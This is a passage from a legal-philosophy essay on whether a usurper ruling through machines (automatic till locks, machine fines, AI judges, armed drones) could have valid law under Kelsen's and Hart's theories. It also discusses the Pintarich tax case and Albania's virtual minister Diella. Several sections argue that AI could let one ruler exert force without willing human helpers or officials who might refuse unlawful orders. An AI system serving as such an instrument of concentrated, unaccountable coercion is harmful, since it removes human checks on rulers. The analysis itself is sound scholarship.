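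Waldron develops Fuller's idea using "self-application", a term from the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks. Law generally relies on self-application, meaning that people apply published norms to their own conduct without waiting for an official to force them. Waldron contrasts this with using a cattle prod to drive cows or a dog to drive sheep, and with screaming a command so that people recoil by reflex. A locked till goes further than a cattle prod, which causes pain but still leaves the cow to move herself.

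Waldron also thinks that applying a norm to a person, unlike dealing with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, requires attention to her point of view, which is why courts hold hearings. If a lock closes every shop at nine, nobody hears from the pharmacist who has a sick child at the counter. A human judge could at least listen to her if she were able to break the curfew and contest the fine.

Waldron accepts that law kills people, locks them up and may force them to go where they would not otherwise go, but he objects to herding them like cattle in the process. He also admits that real legal systems fall short. He mentions American courtrooms where judges can have a disruptive defendant given an electric shock, but doesn't conclude that the United States has no law. When he calls self-application "definitive of law", he contrasts it with systems that work *primarily* by manipulating or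 terrorising people, and a few locked tills would not make a system one of those.

Even a large number of them might not make the decree invalid. Waldron cites a different view from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who also emphasises that law guides action but denies that this necessarily expresses respect for dignity. Coleman says that law can realise attractive ideals that are not part of the concept of law. On his view, the president could make a law that insults the dignity of every shopkeeper in the republic.

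### Brownsword on regulation without norms

*In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) avoids some of this dispute by not treating such devices as norms. Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, predicts that by 2061 "technological management" will be a significant instrument of regulation alongside legal, moral and social norms. He calls it non-normative because a norm concerns what people ought to do, while the design of a product or place can determine what they are able to do. He expects governments to use such designs for health and safety and environmental protection as well as crime control.

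If Brownsword is right, it's a mistake to ask whether a lock is a valid norm, as it would be with a wall. The president could have both a legal order and many locks. Kelsen's upper limit wouldn't count against that legal order, but the president couldn't cite the locks as evidence that people follow his law. The more he relied on locks, the smaller the legal part of his rule would become.

Other writers expect the legal part to shrink greatly. Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law, Another Obituary*, argues that technological management is replacing regulation by rules, and that modern law's distinctive way of judging people will disappear along with it. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, criticises a proposal by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie for computer systems that would give an instant and just answer to practically any legal question. Markou says that what they promise "is no longer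 law". His reason is that legal systems change because people have time to argue, officials have to give reasons, and courts can reinterpret old rules. He is writing about automated prediction and rule-making, but the same reason applies to locks.

Markou adds that his claim is structural and that the machines' decisions could still be formally valid. The system could go on classifying acts as legal and illegal. A judge could therefore agree with everything Markou says about the loss of argument and revision and still hold that the curfew was valid.

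### Preventive coercion in Kelsen's later work

The president may have a better defence in Kelsen's own theory. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen describes legal coercion as a sanction applied by someone the legal order has authorised to use force. A lock that closes before anyone has done wrong does not fit that description.

Kelsen's later work is more open to treating preventive force as a legal act. Rabanos (2025), in *On Force, Effectiveness, and Law in Kelsen*, finds that the second edition of the *Pure Theory of Law* includes coercive acts that are not reactions to an established wrong. Her examples include holding a suspect before trial, confining people who are dangerously mentally ill or contagious, and expropriating property in the public interest.

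Locking every till in the republic goes further than these examples because it restricts every till owner, whereas quarantine depends on a fact about the patient. Rabanos also stresses that Kelsen thought of law as attaching an unpleasant consequence to undesired behaviour and leaving people to choose, rather than forcing them to behave as desired.

The president could, however, redraft his decree from "nobody may trade after nine" to "all tills ought to be locked at nine". The new norm requires a coercive act under a stated condition, and it isn't meaningless, because somebody might fail to lock the tills. Kelsen did not discuss such a norm, but his later account seems to allow it. If a machine can act as a legal organ, it applies the norm every time it locks a till.

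A drawback of the redrafted decree is that it no longer gives shopkeepers a rule to follow, so their position is now closer to that of the patient in quarantine. The decree must also be addressed to someone. As Günther notes, Kelsen defined a legal order as a system of norms regulating human behaviour, so the duty to lock the tills should ultimately fall on a person.

### Counting the 100 shopkeepers

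In the example of 1,000 shopkeepers, 50 broke the curfew, so the curfew as a whole does not reach Kelsen's upper limit. The 100 whom the machines stopped can therefore be counted, and the theorists disagree about how to treat them. The table also shows what would happen if the machines stopped everybody.

| Theorist | 100 of 1,000 stopped | All 1,000 stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Kelsen | 995 of 1,000 | No valid curfew, or 1,000 coercive acts |
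| Hart | 600 or 850 of the 900 who had a choice | Nobody to count |
| Harris | 45 of 50 breaches, as before | No breaches to punish |
| Adams | 995 to 1,000, if the authorities could fine people should the locks fail | 1,000 on the same condition, otherwise none |

Kelsen's total rises by 100 because the 100 avoided the sanction and he ignores their motives. The redrafted decree gives the same total because each locked till counts as an act of enforcement. If the locks stopped everybody and could not fail, the original curfew would be meaningless, and only enforcement under the redrafted decree could be counted.

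Hart also accepts any motive for obedience, but obedience is still something a person does. Someone who pulls at a locked till has neither obeyed nor disobeyed the curfew. It is natural to leave out the 100 people who did this, which reduces the total to 900. Of those, either 600 or 850 obeyed, depending on whether obedience requires knowing the law. Harris counts only how often sanctions follow breaches, so the 100 don't affect his count.

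Adams describes efficacy as the law's capacity to control a population, and a lock controls people more completely than any fine. But by enforcement he means punishments and remedies that respond to a legal wrong, and a lock prevents the wrong from happening. Nor did these people obey in his sense if only the locked till kept them from trading. He can count them only if the authorities could have fined them had the locks failed. If a president replaced his fines with locks and dismantled the system that collected the fines, none of the 100 would count under Adams's test.

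By Günther's, Fuller's and Waldron's accounts, the president did not really govern these 100 people by a rule that evening, so adding them to the total would overstate how far he governs by law. The three supply no totals themselves because they are not trying to measure efficacy.

### How much prevention can an order contain?

Kelsen states his upper limit for single norms. If the curfew became meaningless because nobody could break it, only the curfew would cease to be law, as it would through disuse. The rest of the president's order would stand.

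People could still break much of the law, because machines cannot easily prevent most kinds of wrongdoing. Blocking works best on conduct that requires a device, such as driving a car or making a payment. It is much less useful against assault, perjury or child neglect. Duties to act are also hard to enforce by blocking, although a machine can sometimes perform the duty itself, for instance by deducting tax before wages reach the worker. Günther mentions smart contracts, in which software carries out both sides of a bargain so that neither party can break its promise.

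Vague standards are a further obstacle. Waldron gives the example of a rule requiring people to drive at a reasonable speed in fog. Drivers have to work out for themselves what speed is reasonable, and he thinks that by doing so they share something of the dignity of judges. A control module can't hold a car to a reasonable speed unless somebody first turns "reasonable" into a number.

A microdirective is an instruction that a machine derives from a lawmaker's general goal for a particular person at a particular moment. Günther takes the idea from Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who proposed it in 2017. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a limit of 51.2 miles an hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The driver can still ignore this limit, so a microdirective is not technical prevention in itself, but it gives the control module an exact rule to enforce. Combining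 microdirectives with technical prevention could extend prevention from tills and doors to the many areas of law that now depend on human judgement.

It would also isolate people from one another. Günther points out that if only the state knows everybody's instructions, citizens can't put themselves in each other's place. Two drivers stopped at the same junction could not tell whether the state had treated them alike.

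No author gives a figure for how much prevention is too much. The most natural threshold is modelled on Kelsen's test for efficacy. If an order's norms have to be *by and large* applied and obeyed, they should also be by and large possible to break. A republic that locked its tills, capped the speed of its cars and deducted its taxes at source would easily meet this threshold, because people could still break most of its norms. Even if it prevented a million breaches a day, the objection would not apply to the order as a whole.

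Even below this threshold, a president could struggle to show that his order has replaced the old one. If he installs his locks where his decrees differ from the old law, people can break only the laws he inherited, and their obedience to those is weak evidence that his order has taken over. The locks would show that he controls the tills and the roads, but not that anyone follows his law.

The objection applies to the whole order if prevention becomes general and the president also replaces his human staff with machines. With human judges or ministers, some people can still break the rules of their offices. In the third arrangement, where machines fill every role except his, only he could act differently, and he can hardly break the law when whatever he orders is law. A till might still fail to lock one night, but that would be a malfunction, and nobody would have broken a rule.

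## Is a machine's act of enforcement an official act?

A machine that locks a till may not be applying a rule, if nobody breaks a rule when the till fails to lock. Kelsen's test counts norms that legal organs apply, and the figures for the invented republic have so far assumed that a machine applies a norm when it issues a fine. This assumption matters most when the population is defiant. In the example where 950 of 1,000 shopkeepers broke the curfew and the machines fined 940 of them, Kelsen's total was 990, made up of the 50 who obeyed and the 940 who were fined. If the fines don't count as applying a norm, the total is 50.

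### Kelsen on legal organs

Kelsen points out that a legal sanction is the same sort of act as the wrong that the law tries to prevent. A fine takes somebody's property against her will, as theft does, and an execution kills somebody, as murder does. The difference is that the legal order has authorised a particular individual to use force under particular conditions. Anyone who uses force on those terms acts as an organ of the community, and lawyers attribute the act to the community. For example, when a bailiff removes a debtor's furniture to enforce a judgment, lawyers treat the removal as an act of the state.

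Attribution depends on what the legal order provides, not on what the bailiff privately thinks about the debtor. Kelsen also uses the word "organ" very broadly. People whose settled habits create a rule of customary law hold no office, but he writes that they are organs of the legal order, just as parliament and the courts are. A concept this broad might seem to include a machine.

But Kelsen also ties law closely to human beings. He says law is positive because human acts create and annul it. He defines a norm as the meaning of an act of will by which one person wants another to behave in a certain way. "Help your neighbour" follows logically from "love your neighbour", but legal norms cannot be deduced from the constitution in this way, so somebody with authority has to make them. These norms include court judgments, which Kelsen regards as norms for a single case. He relaxes the requirement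 a little for custom, since people can create customary law without meaning to, but even they must consider themselves bound by some norm.

A fine therefore involves two steps. Somebody first makes the individual norm that this shopkeeper ought to pay 200, and somebody then takes the money. In the republic, machines do both. Taking the money is an act of coercion that creates no new norm, so it is easier to imagine a machine as a bailiff than as a judge.

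### The machine as a tool

The republic's machines may be only equipment, like a hangman's rope, which nobody thinks is an organ of the state. The legal act would then belong to the person who deployed them.

This works well for the automatic fine. Suppose the president decrees that any shop open after nine must pay 200, and an engineer programs the system accordingly. When the president switched the system on, he knew exactly which conditions would trigger a fine, so he arguably willed a fine in every case that meets them, much as an official who signs a stack of identical forms intends each one. That would make him the source of the individual norm against a shopkeeper he has never heard of.

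It is harder to say what the president willed when the system freezes an account. Suppose a statistical model flags likely troublemakers from their spending, and neither the president nor his engineers can predict whom it will flag. He has willed only that the system freeze whichever accounts the model selects. That may be enough for Kelsen, who holds that legal norms can have any content. A decree could make the model's flag the condition for a freeze, and Kelsen's later theory allows some coercive acts against people who have done nothing wrong. Without such a decree, the flag has no legal significance and the freeze is simply a wrong.

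Suppose that an armed drone has orders to fire on armed intruders at the border, and it kills a farmer carrying a rake. Kelsen, as quoted by Rabanos, says that force used by one person against another is "either a delict or a sanction", a delict being a legal wrong. The president's decree did not cover the farmer, so if the drone is a tool, the killing is a wrong committed by whoever sent it out. Even when the drone hits a real intruder, the shot may be only weakly connected to the person who sent the drone, because it selected the target hours later in circumstances that person had not foreseen. We can still hold that person responsible, as we might hold an owner responsible for a dog's bite, but this does not make the shot that person's own act. For the shot to count as an application of law, Kelsen's theory requires a person who applied it.

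The tool reading helps a usurper. Under this reading, the president in the third arrangement, who is the only human left in the state, would be the author of every fine, freeze and killing that his decrees cover. Kelsen sets no minimum number of legal organs, so one president might be enough.

### The machine as an organ

The alternative is to treat the machine itself as the organ. If the president's constitution assigns the job of fining shopkeepers to a computer system, the system performs a function that the legal order has assigned. This avoids the fiction that the president made a decision about a woman he has never heard of. The account freeze is also easier to explain, because the model's selection is the decision. On this view, the drone could have exceeded its authority when it shot the farmer, as a police officer could, although putting it on trial would serve little purpose.

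Kelsen's wording counts against treating a machine's act of enforcement as an official act. He writes of individuals and human acts, and Rabanos likewise describes legal sanctions as imposed by human subjects whom the legal order specifies. Kelsen's reasons count against it less clearly. When he says that human acts create positive law, he is contrasting it with natural law, which its supporters derive from nature or pure reason. The output of a fining system is not natural law, because people built the system and can change what it does.

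The requirement of an act of will is the more serious obstacle. Whether a machine can will anything, or accept a rule, is a separate and difficult question, but it matters less for some jobs than for others. If a human judge has already ordered a fine, the machine that collects it need not will anything. In the first arrangement, where the judges are human, the computer takes the money before any judge has looked at the case. If the shopkeeper contests the fine and loses, the judge supplies the missing act of will afterwards by ruling against her. If she does not contest it, nobody ever supplies that act. A later ruling cannot solve the problem for the drone, because it selects the target and fires before a judge could hear anyone.

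### No legal act at all

If no person willed the outcome and the machine has no will, perhaps nobody performed a legal act. Kelsen describes something similar when he compares law with religion. Believers may regard a sinner's illness or death as a punishment, but they attribute it to a superhuman authority, never to the community. The shopkeeper's missing 200 would then be no more the result of a legal act than that illness or a bank error is.

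The claim that nobody applied a norm is hard to believe of a fine that has a published tariff and that somebody deliberately programmed. It is easier to believe of an account freeze if the model has changed its own criteria since anyone last checked them and no decree refers to its results. The claim could also be true of the farmer, even if somebody owes his family compensation.

This reading would be disastrous for the president, because he could control the whole country without applying any law. It could also harm his subjects, because someone who wants to hold the state to a decision in her favour has to show that the state made one. An Australian taxpayer lost his case because he could not show this.

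### Pintarich: a computer-generated letter

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men and then entered information into a template for bulk letters. The computer system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and it went out before Celantano had read it. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

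The tax office later called the letter a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its waiver power in 2014 and could not use it again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia therefore had to decide whether the letter was a decision.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly thought he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000. The two judges admitted that the result might seem unfair, but considered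 the facts unusual and the problem unlikely to arise often. They also accepted that their account of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that every decision involves a human mind was becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with an error and signed it unread, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference in this case. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

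On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success, according to a commentary from The Tax Institute (2018). The majority's ruling therefore settled the case.

Pintarich concerned a template letter and a disputed waiver, so it differs from a case in which an AI system imposes fines. The majority's reasoning still suggests that a fine which no human considered would not be a decision, unless a statute provided otherwise. The view that nobody performed a legal act may also benefit the government. The tax office avoided being bound by its own letter by proving that its officer had not thought about the interest. A president whose system froze the wrong account could make the same excuse, though Kerr's approach would make that much harder.

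### Statutes that authorise automated decisions

A legislature can avoid this problem by enacting that a program's output counts as an agency's decision. Kerr cites section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. The statute attributes the result directly to the agency, so the program doesn't need to have a mind. This fits Kelsen's idea that the legal order determines which acts are its own, though it seems to make his requirement of an act of will harder to defend.

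Under a general provision in German law, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits this and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement in the matter. A fixed fine for opening after nine might satisfy the second condition. Freezing the accounts of likely troublemakers almost certainly would not, because somebody has to judge who is likely to cause trouble. The provision suits routine decisions, so it is even less suited to choosing whom to shoot.

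### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would handle public procurement, as Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) recounts. It had started that January as an assistant on the state's online services portal. The government's website, quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, calls Diella a minister of state and mentions 36,000 documents that carry its digital seal.

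Despite the virtual minister's title, the two presidential decrees behind it only made the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, arguing that the president had no power to create a new ministerial structure and had violated the rules for appointing ministers.

The court rejected their application on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the majority did not rule on the merits. It held that the provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court could review in the abstract. It also held that the members could not bring a dispute over constitutional powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

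The majority nevertheless called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found nothing in the decrees to show that the president had appointed it to the Council of Ministers. The court said that public powers come from the constitution and statute, and that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace them. The body or official who holds the power remains responsible for whatever officials do through an AI system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with its data.

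Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They wanted the court to decide the case on its merits, and argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They said that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, and so was more than a political choice or a matter of image.

Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) notes that the ruling left the arrangement in force. Albania therefore still had a virtual minister in November 2026, although its Constitutional Court did not regard Diella as a minister. The majority clearly favoured the reading of Diella as a tool, but its remarks carry limited weight as a precedent because it rejected the application on procedural grounds. On that reading, a document with Diella's seal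 would get its legal force from the human office with the power to issue it.

### The usurper's authority to delegate

In all these examples, a machine's output has legal effect only because an existing law gives it that effect, usually by assigning a power to a human office. Even Kerr's dissent depends on this. He says that if a dog catcher sent out a tax demand, the recipient could safely disregard it, because it wouldn't even seem to have legal effect. Celantano's letter was different because he had authority over Pintarich's interest.

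The president of the invented republic could decree, in his own version of section 35a, that every output of the enforcement system is a decision of the treasury. But the old constitution gives him no authority to do this. His decree is law only if his legal order is valid, and on Kelsen's test that requires the order to be efficacious. If the machines' fines are part of the evidence for efficacy, the argument is circular. The fines count as applications of law because the decree authorises them, and the decree is valid because there are enough such applications.

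Human enforcement raises the same problem. Soldiers who make arrests for a usurper are legal organs only if his order is valid, and their arrests are part of what makes it efficacious. Kelsen's theory can avoid this circularity by treating the new constitution as a hypothesis. A lawyer can work out whom it would authorise and what it would have them do, and then check whether events by and large match. She presupposes the new basic norm only if they do, and she can then interpret the earlier arrests as legal acts too. The same procedure should work for machines if a machine can be either a legal organ or the tool of one. So the circularity doesn't by itself prevent the president from passing Kelsen's test.

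Neither side can simply borrow the existing law. The president's lawyers cannot rely on section 35a or the Australian statute, because those provisions only show that a lawful legislature can authorise automated decisions. His opponents cannot rely on *Pintarich* either, because if his decrees are law, he can abolish the requirement of a mental process, and if they are not, his fines are unlawful however much thought went into them.

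Even if fines issued by machines count towards efficacy, they are not a sign, unlike arrests by soldiers, that officials are willing to enforce the order. That willingness is required by Hart's test but not by Kelsen's.

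## Whose acceptance does Hart require?

The second condition of Hart's test requires officials to accept the rule of recognition as a shared standard. In the invented republic, that rule makes the president's decrees the highest law. Whether enough people accept it depends on who counts as an official and how small the accepting group may be.

### Judges, or everyone in public office

Hart never lists who counts as an official. In *The Foundations of a Legal System* he writes that the rule of recognition exists as a practice of "the courts, officials, and private persons", which covers almost everybody. But when he explains why officials must do more than obey, he relies mostly on courts. Judges have to treat the rule as "a public, common standard of correct judicial decision", and he warns of ordinary people receiving contradictory orders from different judges. He also says courts are special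 because, when a court identifies a rule as law, its statement has an authority that a lawyer's or a neighbour's opinion lacks.

Joseph Raz gave courts priority outright. Howarth and Stark (2017) report in *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules* that he separated institutions that create norms from institutions that apply them, and called some of the latter, including courts, "primary". The police also apply the law but are not primary institutions, and Raz thought that only primary institutions were essential to a legal system. He presumed that Hart agreed.

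Howarth and Stark, two Cambridge legal scholars, think this makes Hart's class of officials too narrow. They point out that he repeatedly mentions courts "or other officials", and that his examples include a minister who makes rules and a county council that makes by-laws. In their view, Hart wants officials to share a rule of recognition so that the state does not give people contradictory instructions, and a general or a police chief can cause that problem as easily as a judge. They are probably right about Hart's text, but they allow that Raz's view might work for identifying the bare minimum that a legal system needs, which is what matters for a usurper.

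If acceptance by judges is enough, the first arrangement can meet Hart's condition, because the republic's judges are human and can accept the new constitution and criticise colleagues who ignore it. Machine police would not prevent this, just as human constables who follow orders without caring where the law comes from would not. But the judges' rulings must have some effect. Hart thinks a legal system clearly exists when people generally obey the rules that officials recognise as valid, and he classes courts whose orders have no effect in the territory under the "pathology of legal systems". If the machines went on fining shopkeepers whom the judges had cleared, the judges' acceptance would do little to show that the president had established a legal system.

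On the broader reading, the first arrangement needs more people to accept the rule, including any ministers and police commanders. The president could also make Hart's condition harder to meet by declaring his machines to be police officers. Ehrenberg (2011), in *The Anarchist Official*, argues that a theorist like Hart, who bases law on social practice, cannot make acceptance part of the definition of an official, because each legal system decides for itself who its officials are. Ehrenberg has human officials in mind, but his argument seems to apply to machines with official titles too. Hart's condition would then require the machines to accept the rule, a problem the president might avoid by classifying them as equipment.

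The second arrangement, with machine judges under human ministers, does worse on Raz's view because the courts' acceptance is what counts, even if the ministers sincerely accept the president's constitution. Even on the broader reading, Hart expects acceptance from the courts. The president might avoid this problem if his ministers could overrule the machine judges and regularly did so. The ministers would then settle what the law was, and Raz might have to treat them as the republic's real court.

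### What thirty British officials said

Howarth and Stark also tested whether officials other than judges share a rule of recognition and accept it in Hart's sense. They interviewed thirty serving and retired senior civil servants, military officers, chief constables and chief executives of local councils, just under half of those they approached. Each person discussed two or three recent episodes that had strained British constitutional rules. One was the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the head of the armed forces asked for a clear statement that the war was legal before he committed his troops.

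The officials agreed about Parliament's power at home. Just under half discussed whether Parliament could make laws that violated human rights, and twelve clearly supported its unlimited power to legislate. Another official called retrospective legislation "wrong and dictatorial", but said he was speaking as a citizen.

They disagreed about international law. All the military officers put it above Acts of Parliament, while one former head of a government department said there was no such thing as binding international law. Another former civil servant believed the Cabinet could change the constitution. About half of those from central government made comments implying that the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, could settle what the law is, which on the conventional view only courts can do.

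Howarth and Stark asked officials what they would do if a minister told them to act unlawfully, to find out whether they accepted the rules or merely went along with them. An official who refuses is at least implicitly criticising the minister, which is the attitude Hart has in mind. Many said they would refuse. But one former department head had carried out an order with "no legal base" after the minister put it in writing, although he was sure a court would strike the action down.

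Howarth and Stark conclude that Hart's second condition may not describe how Britain is governed, or may leave out part of it. Their sample was small, but a single dissenter is enough to disprove complete uniformity. The sample cannot show how common dissent is, however, and it included more retired civil servants than serving ones. The study also left out judges, so it has little bearing on Hart's condition if Raz is right about whose acceptance matters.

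Britain plainly has a legal system, so on the broader reading Hart's condition must allow a fair amount of disagreement. The president, too, would still have a legal order if his ministers disagreed about whether treaties bind the republic.

Machines would probably apply the president's constitution more uniformly than these thirty people apply Britain's. But Hart calls behaviour that merely converges a habit, and says a rule exists only if people also take the internal point of view towards it. Replacing the president's civil servants with machines would remove the disagreements, but also the people who might have told him that an order was unlawful.

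### The sheep and the gunman

Hart imagines a society in which only the officials accept the rule of recognition and everyone else merely obeys. He writes that such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he sees little reason to deny that it has a legal system.

In *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart applies the same thought to real states. A ruling group can use the law to keep another group permanently inferior, and his examples are slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. The oppressed group may be large or small compared with its masters, depending on the masters' means of coercion, their solidarity and discipline, and how far their victims can organise. Better means of coercion therefore allow a smaller group to rule a larger one, and the president's machines would be very effective.

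Hart still requires a ruling group that accepts the rules, because he distinguishes law from the commands of a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over money. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, he says that law involves an element of authority that the gunman's situation lacks. As Ehrenberg explains Hart's distinction, the clerk is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to. She would have a legal obligation, even if she did not accept the rules herself, if the demand came from a system whose key officials accepted its rules as reasons for acting and for criticising others.

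The same holds for a shopkeeper who pays the curfew fine only because she cannot stop the machine from taking it. If the republic's judges accept the constitution under which the president imposed the fine, she may legally owe it even though she rejects the constitution. If nobody accepts the constitution, she is in the same position as the bank clerk.

### Judges who serve out of fear

A president with machines could also watch his judges and punish any who ruled against him. Hart lists several reasons why people might accept a legal system, including long-term self-interest, tradition and the wish to do as others do. He adds that some may keep accepting it after deciding that they morally ought not to. He does not list fear, and Ehrenberg takes him to exclude it for the officials whose acceptance matters. An official who acts only from fear will ignore the rule whenever he is sure of escaping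 punishment, so the threat guides him rather than the rule. A judge who wants to keep his salary can still accept the rule, since he treats following it as a way to get what he wants.

Ehrenberg discusses a game of tennis played under threat. The players can follow the rules, and the umpire can apply them as long as the calls are easy. In a hard case, if the threat is "decide as you are directed", the umpire is no longer applying the rules. If it is "decide correctly", the threat does not help him work out the correct answer.

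A frightened judge in the republic might likewise handle ordinary curfew cases. But suppose a pharmacist has opened after nine to give medicine to a sick child, and the judge must decide whether she was trading. If he asks only what the president wants, he is no longer applying the curfew.

Howarth and Stark are more lenient. They think an official who disapproves of the constitution but convincingly pretends to approve of it takes the internal point of view, because he helps to keep his colleagues in line. On their reading, the judge's private terror may not matter if he rebukes colleagues who ignore the president's decrees. Raz describes an anarchist who becomes a judge and follows the law most of the time so that he can disobey it on the few occasions when disobedience will do the most damage. Raz thinks the anarchist can still follow the rule of recognition, so the president may get the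 acceptance he needs even from an enemy.

Ehrenberg doubts that someone who believes law gives people only prudential reasons to act, such as avoiding punishment, could accept a rule requiring him to impose legal duties. If a legal system can nevertheless function with such people in key positions, he concludes, then Hart's theory needs amending. His real-life example is Jón Gnarr, a self-declared anarchist who became mayor of Reykjavik in 2010 without the city's legal system collapsing. The example is weak evidence, because nobody in the mayor's office answered when Ehrenberg asked what they believed about the law.

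According to Ehrenberg, the political philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a government could rest on a "net of fear", in which everyone except the sovereign complies only because they fear what the others would do to them. Ehrenberg thinks Hart could accept that such a government is possible and still deny that it is a legal system, since it would be the gunman's situation on a larger scale.

### Why rulers have needed willing helpers

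Some writers have doubted that a ruler could get even that far by force alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asks how the few govern the many when the many are always stronger. He answers that government rests "on opinion only". People obey because they think the government is useful, has a right to power, or protects what they regard as rightful property. Hume applies this even to the harshest regimes. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he must have led his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

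Hume accepts that fear adds to a ruler's power, but denies that it could be the foundation. A tyrant is one man, and his own strength "can reach but a small way". Anyone who fears him must therefore believe that other people will do what he says. That belief may be mistaken, as when each soldier in a coup thinks the others have already gone over to the plotters. Hume's account allows for this, since he says a ruler's power may rest on the opinion people presume others to have.

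Hart makes a similar claim in *Laws and Morals*. Before anyone can impose a system of rules by force, "there must be a sufficient number who accept it voluntarily", and without their cooperation nobody can establish the coercive power of law and government. His wider argument in the chapter starts from the fact that humans are roughly equal in strength. If some were vastly stronger than the rest, he says, the weak would have to submit to them on the best terms they could get, and several "strong men" would probably fight over scarce resources. He compares this with relations between states, whose differences in strength had for centuries made organised sanctions impossible.

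These are claims about how human power works. Hume's depends on the limits of one person's strength, and Hart says that some truths about law are "contingent on human beings and the world they live in". He means truths such as the need for sanctions, but his claim about voluntary cooperation seems to be contingent in the same way. If AI can replace a ruler's personnel, as Forethought expects, both claims could become false. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could exert force far beyond his own strength without having to win over human guards.

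None of this would change Hart's definition of law. Until now a ruler has needed willing helpers to have any power, and if those helpers shared his rule of recognition, they also enabled his commands to be law. With machines he could have the power without the helpers, and would then resemble a gunman whom nobody could resist. Hart may be speaking of the coercive power *of law*, in which case acceptance is already part of what he means and machines could not make Hart's claim false. The president would be no better off on that reading, because force without anyone's acceptance would still not be the force of law.

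### A state with one official

In the third arrangement, the president is the only human who works for the state. If the machines cannot accept the rule of recognition, he is the only official who could, and meeting Hart's test depends on whether one person's habit of following his own rules can be a shared official practice.

Hart's theory allows a rule that whatever one person specifies is to be done. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of his book, Hart describes an absolute monarch called Rex. People at first merely obey Rex's threats, but they later accept such a rule, which gives him a right to legislate. Hart adds that Rex's own legislation could bind him. Unlike Rex's subjects, however, the president's subjects may only fear him and not accept the rule.

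The best case for the president starts from the purpose of Hart's condition, which is to give officials a common standard so that contradictory decisions do not destroy the legal system's unity. A single official has no colleagues to contradict, so his republic would have more unity than any state with a supreme court. Hart also says that no definite number of people has to treat a rule as a standard, and compares the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

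The president might even display something like Hart's critical attitude. Suppose that under his constitution, a decree is law only if he has signed and published it. Suppose also that he fines everyone on a street under a draft he forgot to sign. When he notices the mistake, he calls the fines unlawful and returns the money. Hart includes self-criticism among the signs that people accept a rule.

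The president also doesn't need a superior to make him follow the rules. Kramer, in *In Defense of Hart*, considers rules that require lower officials to defer to higher ones. Those at the top have nobody to defer to, but they uphold the rules by criticising and, if necessary, punishing subordinates who break them. The president could similarly correct a machine that enforced an unsigned decree.

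The case against him is stronger. Hart requires officials to appraise "their own and each other's deviations", and the president has nobody to exchange criticism with. Kramer's top officials have human subordinates who take part in the same practice, but the president has only machines, and correcting a machine may be no different from repairing a clock. The argument from unity also fails, because for Hart a legal system has no unity if each judge applies the rule of recognition "for his part only", and the president can apply it only that way.

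The president's self-criticism for forgetting to sign his decree may not be what Hart means, either. Kramer distinguishes criticism for departing from a shared standard from criticism for mere imprudence. Someone who neglects to save for retirement has been foolish but has not broken a social rule. The president may likewise be annoyed with himself only because unsigned decrees cause confusion, which is bad for him. He could also have decided that morning that signatures were no longer necessary. Nobody in his state could have told him that he was wrong, so it is hard to say what the rule had required of him.

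Hart discusses treating all of a state's officials as one person who issues orders through various agents. He calls this description of ordinary states at best a convenient shorthand and at worst a "disastrously confusing piece of mythology". It would be literally true in the third arrangement. But the idea belongs to the theory that law consists of a sovereign's orders, which Hart rejected because it leaves out the acceptance of rules.

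When Rex dies, his son has a right to legislate from the first day only if people already accept a rule of succession. Their habit of obeying the father gives the son no such right. If the president programmed his machines to obey his daughter after his death, the curfew might continue without interruption, but no group would have accepted the rule that made her his successor. The machines would enforce her decrees as effectively as they had enforced his, but her decrees would have no better claim to be law than his did.

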